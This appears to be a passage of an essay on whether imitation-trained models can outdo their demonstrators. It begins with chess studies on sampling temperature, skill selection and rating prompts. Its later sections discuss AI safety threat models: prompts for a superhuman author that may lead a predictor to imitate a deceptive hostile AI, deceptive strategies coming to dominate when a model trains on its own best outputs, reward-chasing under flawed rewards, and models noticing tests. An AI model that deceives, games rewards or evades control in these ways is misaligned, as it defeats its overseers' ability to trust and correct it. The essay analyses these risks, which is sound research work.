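Each model played 300 games against three levels of Stockfish, a strong chess program. The researchers had estimated each level's rating from games against other programs on Lichess. When the models almost always played their most probable move, the 1000 and 1300 models both reached a rating of about 1500, but the 1500 model did not exceed its cap. The 1000 model was therefore rated roughly 450 to 500 points above the best players it was trained on. Ratings from games against programs may not exactly match ratings from games against people, but that seems unlikely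 to explain such a large gap.

### Sampling and voting

Faithful imitation cannot explain this result. Suppose that each recorded move is equally likely to come from any of k players, whatever the position. A perfectly trained model then gives each move the average of the players' probabilities:

p(move | position) = (1/k) × Σ pᵢ(move | position)

Sampling from this average amounts to picking a player at random for every move. The model's expected score is therefore the average of the players' scores, which cannot exceed the best player's. This is Proposition 1 in *Transcendence*, and it holds even with unlimited data.

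The result changes with the temperature τ, a number that controls how random the sampling is. The program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, two moves with probabilities of 60% and 40% become 69% and 31%, and at 0.1 they become 98% and 2%. Near zero, the model almost always plays the most probable move, which works like a majority vote among the players. By Proposition 2, sampling at a low enough temperature beats every player if and only if this vote does.

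A majority vote can be more accurate than any of its voters. Suppose three players face the same three positions and each errs in a different one, so each scores 67%. The averaged model gives the right move a probability of 67% in every position, so sampling from it also scores 67%. Always playing the most probable move scores 100%, because two of the three players find the right move in every position.

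The players can be much weaker if their mistakes are scattered. Suppose each player knows the right move in only one of the three positions, a different one for each, and picks at random from 20 legal moves in the other two. Each player scores only 37%. But averaged over the players, the right move in every position has a probability of 37% and each wrong move only 3%, so the vote is still always right. Even a single player is enough if that player's mistakes are random.

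A low sampling temperature works like a majority vote because it amplifies whatever is most common, so the model loses its advantage when the players share the same mistakes. A guidance weight instead amplifies what distinguishes good work from typical work.

### Gains in a few positions

The researchers examined 100 games that the 1000 model played against Stockfish's weakest level. In each position, they compared the move the model chose at near-zero temperature with 100 moves sampled from it at a temperature of 1. They used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move.

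The low temperature raised that chance by only 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than five points in some positions. Most of the benefit came from large improvements in a few positions. The model also chose Stockfish's preferred move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%.

This fits how weak players often lose. They play reasonably until they make one serious mistake, so avoiding some of those mistakes can change many results. If a player blunders on 5% of moves, only 14% of 38-move games are free of blunders. Halving the blunder rate raises that to 38%.

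### Why the 1500 model did not improve

*Transcendence* suggests that a 1000-rated player plays like a 1500-rated player with added random errors, but that the same isn't true of a 1500-rated player compared with a 2000-rated one. If so, 1500-rated players share most of their mistakes, and a vote can't remove shared mistakes.

As evidence, the researchers measured how much players' moves varied in positions that appeared more than 100 times in a sample of a million games. Moves varied less as the rating cap rose. This support is only indirect, because such common positions come mainly from openings and endgames, and the measure does not separate good moves from bad ones. None of the three models reached a rating much above 1500, so part of the limit may instead come from the network, which is small and never sees the board.

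Low temperatures also helped outside chess, improving the answers of language models with 163 million to 7 billion parameters on a reading-comprehension test.

### Choosing and combining specialists

Proposition 1 assumes that every player contributes equally in every position. Without that assumption, a model can beat all its demonstrators even when it samples faithfully. Suppose one player finds the right move 90% of the time in openings and 50% in endgames, and another does the reverse. Each averages 70% over an equal mix of the two phases. If each player supplies 80% of the recorded moves in their stronger phase, the model finds the right move 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82% of the time.

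Abreu and colleagues call this skill selection, and they call the removal of individual errors skill denoising. For two experts a and b, they prove that beating both through selection requires

E[(r_a(x) − r_b(x)) × (g(a | x) − g(b | x))] > 0

Here r is an expert's expected reward on input x, and g is the probability that an example of x comes from that expert. The expert who does better on an input must therefore tend to supply more of the data about it. In the chess example, the product is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 in both phases. Real players may meet this condition to some extent, since people who have studied an opening probably play it more often.

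Abreu and colleagues tested selection with invented facts divided into 5,000 topics. Even when each simulated expert knew only 1% of the facts, a model trained on enough experts answered nearly every question correctly, as long as the experts wrote mainly about what they knew.

They also tested skill generalization, in which a model answers questions that no single expert could. For example, one expert might know where a painter was born and another might know who is mayor of that town, and the model has to name the mayor of the painter's birthplace. A language model with a billion parameters got 34% of such questions right, compared with 20% for a baseline that used simple shortcuts, such as guessing based on which names occur together.

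Letting the model write out the intermediate step raised its accuracy to more than 60%. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns the task back into selection, because for each step, some expert knows the answer. Like stitching in control tasks, generalization joins pieces from the demonstrators into something new.

Their framework leaves out skill discovery, which presumably means learning an ability that is not in the data, even in pieces. *Transcendence* similarly cautions that removing errors does not show that a model can find solutions that human experts cannot.

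### Asking for a rating

None of these methods requires asking the model for better work. Other chess models take players' ratings as an input, so a user can explicitly request a level of play. Most of these models are designed to predict a person's moves, including mistakes.

*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao et al., 2024) trained one model on 11 rating categories. The top category covers everyone above 2000, so users cannot request a higher level. In 27% of a random sample of positions, the probability of the correct move rose steadily with the requested rating. The original Maia, which used a separate model for each rating band, showed this pattern in only 1% of the same positions.

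Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, measured playing strength directly. Their model, Allie, has 355 million parameters and learned from 91 million fast games on Lichess, sampled to give each rating band roughly equal weight. They represent a rating as a blend of two learned vectors, one for 500 and one for 3000. Four versions of Allie and the original Maia played a total of 7,483 games against people. The versions of Allie had these estimated strengths:

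| Version of Allie | Rating requested | Strength against 1100-rated players | Strength against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples its moves | Opponent's rating | 1134 | 2136 |
| Plays the most probable move | 2500 | 1799 | 2260 |
| Uses a fixed amount of search | Opponent's rating | 1180 | 2318 |
| Searches more where people think longer | Opponent's rating | 1196 | 2528 |

The plain model played almost exactly at 1100 when asked for that rating, but fell 364 points short when asked for 2500. Always playing the most probable move recovered only 124 of those points. Allie therefore still played well below the strong players it was imitating, whereas the smaller models had outplayed the weak players they were trained on.

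Search, in which the program tries out possible continuations before it moves, closed the gap. The adaptive version ran about 50 trials per position on average. Allie had learned to judge positions from human games alone, so the improvement did not depend on copying a stronger program. Asking for a high rating evidently did not replace the calculation that strong players do.

### Ratings above 2600

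Maia-3, which Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, introduced, accepts requests far above any human rating. Its two learned vectors stand for ratings of 0 and 5000, and a rating k becomes

vector(k) = γ × weak + (1 − γ) × strong, where γ = (5000 − k) / 5000

The strongest human players are rated around 3000, which gives a blend of 40% weak and 60% strong. A user could ask for 4000, which would be 20% weak and 80% strong, but human games include no examples of how to respond to that blend. Monroe and colleagues report that Maia-3 predicts 57.1% of human moves, but this figure does not measure how well it plays when asked for a particular rating.

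In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) describes Maia-3's response to ratings as unreliable above about 2600. Carlson trained a small additional network to adjust Maia-3's predictions using Stockfish's analysis of Maia-3's 16 most probable moves. This reduced prediction error by less than 1% for players rated between 2500 and 2800, but by 21.9% for players above 3000.

A smaller experiment separated the effect of the analysis from that of extra training on games by highly rated players. For players above 3000, the extra training alone reduced the error by about 0.5%, while adding Stockfish's analysis brought the reduction to 10.1%. These figures measure prediction rather than playing strength, but like Allie's results, they suggest that a network choosing moves without search lacks some of the calculation that strong players do.

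High ratings can also be misleading labels. Before Carlson filtered the data, 76–98% of the moves in the samples rated above 3000 came from declared computer programs and accounts flagged for breaking Lichess's rules. A model trained on unfiltered data might therefore imitate computers when asked to play at a 3000 rating. It could then outplay every human in its data without playing better than the best examples it learned from.

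### Knowledge that a low rating hides

A model asked to play at a low rating can still have the knowledge needed to play better. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders when asked to play at a low rating but finds the best move when asked to play at a high one. Simple classifiers could detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, in the model's internal state with about 96% accuracy, whatever the requested rating.

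Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the model's last layer, separately for each of 71 concepts. At the lowest ratings, this raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 82.8%. When they trained that layer only on the internal states produced by the highest rating, the share was still 80.0%. The low rating had mainly changed how the model used its knowledge rather than whether it had that knowledge.

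However, Jiao and colleagues included only positions in which Maia-2 already found the best move at its highest rating, and used those moves as the training target. The experiment could therefore recover the model's best play but not reveal anything stronger.

### Ratings in language-model prompts

Game records often begin with a header that gives the players' names and ratings, so a language model can receive a rating as ordinary text. There is little evidence that giving it a higher rating makes it play better. *ChessGPT* (2023) reports that giving its language model different ratings made only minor differences, and suggests that the model may have learned an average way of playing.

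*Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) reports that the best results came from prompts that called a chess-trained language model a "chess grandmaster" and restricted it to a list of legal moves. The list could have helped by itself, so this does not show that the grandmaster label improved the model's play.

In *UniMaia*, Siu and Istead (2026) gave headers with the players' actual ratings to GPT-3.5, which predicted about 55% of human moves in a set of fast games. They did not test whether raising those ratings would make the model play better.

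Their own model, UniMaia, responded more clearly to ratings. It uses a language model to process the prompt and adjust a separate network already trained to play strong chess. Its move probabilities generally shifted smoothly as the rating in the prompt changed.

### Removing errors and extrapolating a rating

In the experiment with capped ratings, the models outplayed the players they learned from without extrapolating, because no one prompted them with a higher rating. A vote over the players' moves helps only where the right move is already the most common one, and it stops helping once individual players' errors have been removed.

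To extrapolate, a model would have to learn how play changes with rating and continue that trend beyond the highest rating in its data. A model trained on players rated 800 to 1300 might learn that stronger players leave fewer pieces undefended, and so leave even fewer undefended itself when asked to play at 1800. It would have more trouble producing a plan that only 1800-rated players know, since nothing in the data would suggest it.

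A direct test would be to train a model on games labelled with ratings up to 1300, then ask it to play at 1300 and at 1800, using the same temperature for both. Any extra strength at 1800 would come from requesting the higher rating. None of these chess experiments made that comparison, but two of them hint at what might happen.

In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) varied the rating given to Maia-3 from 700 to 2500. In positions that offered a strong attacking move, higher ratings made the model less likely to give away a piece and shifted the computation behind its moves into deeper layers.

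That shift slowed towards the top of the range. For moves in which a rook attacks the king and queen at once, the average depth of the computation increased by 0.31 layers between ratings of 700 and 1200, but by only 0.05 between 2000 and 2500. If the trend continued, asking for a rating of 3000 would add little depth, although depth is not the same as playing strength.

UniMaia's training games included no ratings below 600. When Siu and Istead asked the model for ratings far below that, its play stopped getting weaker and became somewhat stronger again, probably because the underlying network had learned to play well.

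## Whether imitation keeps AI systems at human level

A chess model trained only on weak players' games gets little information about how strong players plan. Some people apply the same reasoning to human text as a whole, and expect a system trained only to imitate it to be no more capable than people. That would limit what AI could add to science, but it would also be reassuring, because such a system would be no better at harmful tasks than a skilled person.

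The argument for a human-level limit is that people wrote the data, so even a perfect imitator given an ideal request would produce work only as good as that of the best people. Marks (2022), in *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, accepts a version of this argument, in which an imitator of human attempts, asked for a high score, should reach the upper end of human ability but not go much further. Marks allows that asking for more than the best human score may bring a limited gain, citing the original decision transformer paper, but the only such result in that paper was the doubtful one on Seaquest.

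A similar argument applies to motives. People recording demonstrations avoid knocking over vases, so an imitator should too, even if breaking one doesn't affect its score. For the same reason, Marks thinks an imitator is less likely to deceive people, resist being switched off or exploit flaws in its scoring. One commenter on Marks's post objects that an imitator may behave wildly if it accidentally gets too close to a vase, because no demonstration covers that situation.

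Whether imitation limits a system's ability is a separate question from whether it guarantees human-like motives. A system could outdo every mathematician and still show ordinary human restraint, or it could be no smarter than a person and act on aims that no person has. Human-like motives are also not always good, since people lie and cheat.

### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

Imitation seems a weaker limit on ability when we consider that predicting text can be harder than writing it. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, imagines a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors, such as "8,051, 83, 97". The writer only had to choose 83 and 97 and multiply them. A model that predicts the line from left to right sees 8,051 first and has to factor it to predict the rest. With large primes, the multiplication stays easy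 while the factoring becomes extremely hard.

Ordinary text can also be harder to predict than to write. Scientists write a results section after seeing the results, but a model has to predict how the experiment turned out. An author may spend hours on a paragraph that the model must predict word by word, with a fixed amount of computation for each word.

The argument for a human ceiling doesn't account for the information an imitator lacks. The imitator models p(y | x), where x is only the text so far, but the person who wrote y usually knew more than that. To match the data perfectly, the imitator has to make up for the missing information, which can take more ability than the author had.

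However, a model doesn't gain an ability just because its training task requires it. Yudkowsky says that GPT models obviously won't learn to factor large numbers, and commenters on the post add that we can infer little from the lowest possible loss about the loss a real network will reach. Playing chess and calculating digits of pi also leave room for more skill than any person has. These objections leave the narrower claim that training keeps rewarding better prediction after a model passes human level. The reward for a skill probably depends on how much text it helps to predict. Learning to factor would hardly change the average loss, while a better sense of how experiments turn out would help to predict a great deal of scientific writing.

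Even if a model did acquire such an ability, it might still write like the authors it imitates until some request brought out the difference. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who works out which mistakes a person would make and then acts them out, without being equally prone to error herself. Similarly, Maia-2 blundered when asked to play at a low rating, although it had the knowledge to find the best move.

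The objection is mainly about ability, but it also makes it less certain that the system would have human-like motives. Yudkowsky thinks it would be surprising if a system trained on a task so unlike being a person ended up thinking like one. Its text could still sound human, as the actress does, so sounding human is weak evidence about the process that produced the text.

### Asking for an author better than any human

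The obvious way to bring out hidden ability is to present the text as the work of someone better than any human. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) examines what might happen if a language model is a predictor that infers which circumstances most likely led to the text in its prompt and then continues accordingly. Labeling the text as the work of a brilliant author doesn't make the label true.

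The AI alignment problem is the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. When a version of GPT-3.5 was given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that no single solution exists. When it was also told that the document was a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, it wrote an introduction that promised a full solution. The supposed source clearly changed what the model wrote, but the introduction consisted of generalities.

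One reason such requests may fail is that fiction often explains them better. By Bayes' rule,

p(author | prompt) ∝ p(author) × p(prompt | author)

Suppose that, by the model's estimates, one author in a billion is a superhuman expert, and half of such experts' texts would open like the prompt. Suppose also that one author in a thousand writes fiction, and one in 10,000 of their texts opens this way. The prompt is then 200 times as likely to come from fiction as from a real superhuman expert, so the model should write what a novelist would have such an expert say.

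A prompt may also fail if the model infers that someone is pretending. If the text looks like a prompt designed to extract an answer, the most likely continuation may be more prompt. Requests for research from the future could fail because they look like the work of a present-day writer. Hubinger and colleagues asked an OpenAI model whether excerpts from news articles were authentic. It often labelled an excerpt authentic when the date was before 2022 and inauthentic when the date was later, although it sometimes labelled the same excerpt authentic again when the date was 2100. They tentatively conclude that the model treats text from the future as fiction.

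The problems caused by fiction and pretence may be fixable. Users could add supporting evidence, such as independent reviews and signed endorsements, and developers could tag training text with accurate dates and web addresses.

The possibility of an AI author is harder to deal with. An exceptionally strong game of chess almost certainly came from human players in 1990 and from a computer by 2022. As AI improves in other fields, asking for exceptional work increasingly means asking for an AI's work, without specifying that AI's goals. The model might then imitate an AI that deceives its readers. This could be dangerous even if the model is not especially clever, just as it would be unwise to trust a person doing their best to act like a hostile superintelligence.

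More evidence may not help, because a sufficiently capable AI could fake it. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to a hostile AI already existing and faking the requested result, and 1 in a million to people producing it unaided. The AI is then 100 times more likely to be the author. If the user instead asks for something that people had a 1 in 100 chance of producing, human authors are 100 times more likely than the AI.

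Hubinger and colleagues therefore discuss asking for less ability, among other remedies. Users would make steadily more ambitious requests and stop once the results stopped improving, since going further adds risk without adding ability. The researchers think careful conditioning might safely reach what any conceivable person or group could do. That could exceed anything in the data, because it includes the work of a large team that never existed, but it excludes anything that no conceivable human society could do.

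These inferences assume a model that reasons well about where its text came from. The persona experiments, in which claims of expertise changed style more than accuracy, suggest that present models may respond much more crudely. If the assumption does hold, asking for a superhuman author weakens the guarantee about motives more than the limit on ability, because the model still can't write beyond its own ability but the author it imitates may no longer be human.

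### Training on the best outputs

A developer could also raise a model's performance gradually by adding its best outputs to its training data and then asking it for better ones. RECAP does this with robots. Marks compares the process to an artist who starts by copying great painters, then learns more and more from her own work, and eventually paints very differently from all of them.

Repeated selection alone does not raise the maximum quality a model can reach. If a perfect imitator trains three times on the top 10% of its own outputs, with nothing new added, it ends up producing the top 0.1% of its original distribution. If quality is normally distributed, the average output is then 3.37 standard deviations above the original average, and asking the original model for top 0.1% work would have achieved the same. But if each round's outputs vary as widely around their new average as the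 originals did, three rounds gain about 5.3 standard deviations, a level that fewer than one in ten million of the original works reached.

The extra variety has to come from chance, deliberate exploration or imperfect imitation. Marks points out that a model that copies people less faithfully may improve faster, but close copying was the reason to expect it to be safe. After enough rounds, breaking vases or deceiving people could look both normal and highly rewarded.

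Marks hopes that such behaviour would spread slowly enough for people to notice and correct it. The speed depends on how the model selects its outputs. Marks's preferred method asks for a reward at a high percentile of those earned so far, such as the 95th, which makes the model a quantilizer whose base distribution keeps changing. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 uses a deceptive strategy that earns the highest rewards. Selecting the top 5% makes deception 20 times as common, or one attempt in 500. If each round's outputs replace the previous data, deceptive attempts make up 4% of the total after the second round and 80% after the third.

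Marks also suggests always drawing a fixed share of the data, such as half, from the original human attempts. In this example, that delays the takeover by only about one round, because the top 5% can still consist entirely of deceptive attempts. Human feedback that gives deception a low reward would be more effective if people can recognise the deception.

Hubinger and colleagues see another problem with feeding outputs back. Humans are unlikely to produce a year's worth of research overnight, so a model that receives its own research as input has more evidence that an AI wrote it. They suggest running many short, separate requests instead, but the risks can add up. If each run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of imitating a deceptive AI, this will happen about once in every 1,000 runs on average.

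Training on selected outputs therefore weakens both claims. It can raise a system's ability above the level shown in the original demonstrations and lead it to behave often in ways that people rarely or never demonstrated.

### What reinforcement learning changes

Current AI systems are evidently not confined to human level, since leading models had exceeded human experts in some fields by late 2026. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) describes a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics, including answers to open questions that the company's researchers had long thought about. It also reports transformative abilities in cybersecurity, where the same skills can protect systems or harm them.

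However, these models' training goes beyond imitation, so they do not show what conditioning alone can do. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a second training stage that uses reinforcement learning to teach models to solve science problems, write code and act as assistants. This stage can reward a successful attempt whether or not a person would have made it. In 2024, a commenter on Yudkowsky's post had already called the question of a model trained only on human text "academic".

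In theory, reinforcement learning can amount to a form of conditioning. Marks describes a policy that chooses each attempt with probability proportional to

imitator's probability × exp(reward)

This is the policy that maximises average reward minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the imitator. Sampling target rewards in the right proportions and conditioning the model on each one produces the same policy. It can only make attempts that the imitator might make, but if the rewards are large compared with the divergence penalty, it can concentrate on attempts so rare that nobody would find them by sampling from the imitator.

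OpenAI attributes most new abilities to better prediction, and regards prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as ways to elicit them. It measures prediction by log-perplexity, the average of −log p over the predicted tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. On OpenAI's own code, log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that produced the mathematics. Assuming natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% to 47% across the three models.

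Prediction alone is a poor guide to a finished model's ability, though. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI models, using Anthropic's internal version of a general capability index:

| Model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
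| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicted text best but scored 12 points below o3. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Broader trends support the same conclusion. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz infers from OpenAI's figures that the company's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, and that pretraining has improved again since then. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores on its capability index began rising almost twice as fast in 2024, roughly when laboratories turned to reasoning models and put more effort into reinforcement learning. The timing does not prove that reinforcement learning caused the acceleration.

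None of this settles whether reinforcement learning creates abilities or brings out ones that pretraining already produced. Either could raise a capability score while the loss stayed the same. If it mostly brings them out, Yudkowsky's objection gains support, because predicting human text would have produced superhuman abilities, and a good enough request might bring out some of them. The record of current models is weak evidence about imitation if reinforcement learning mostly creates the abilities. A laboratory could test this by taking one pretrained model and comparing its best results from prompts and quality tags with its results after reinforcement learning, using the same amount of computation per answer.

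Reinforcement learning also weakens the case for human-like motives, since a flawed reward can reinforce behaviour that few people would demonstrate. According to IT之家, Kaplan warns that limiting only pretraining could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, and that models can learn to chase scores if their rewards are badly designed. So far, Anthropic's larger recent models have scored lower for misaligned behaviour in automated tests, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. But Kaplan cautions that models are getting better at noticing when they are being tested, which makes these scores harder to interpret.

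NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants limits on how far AI may surpass people, because it thinks even a perfectly aligned system could end up beyond human control.
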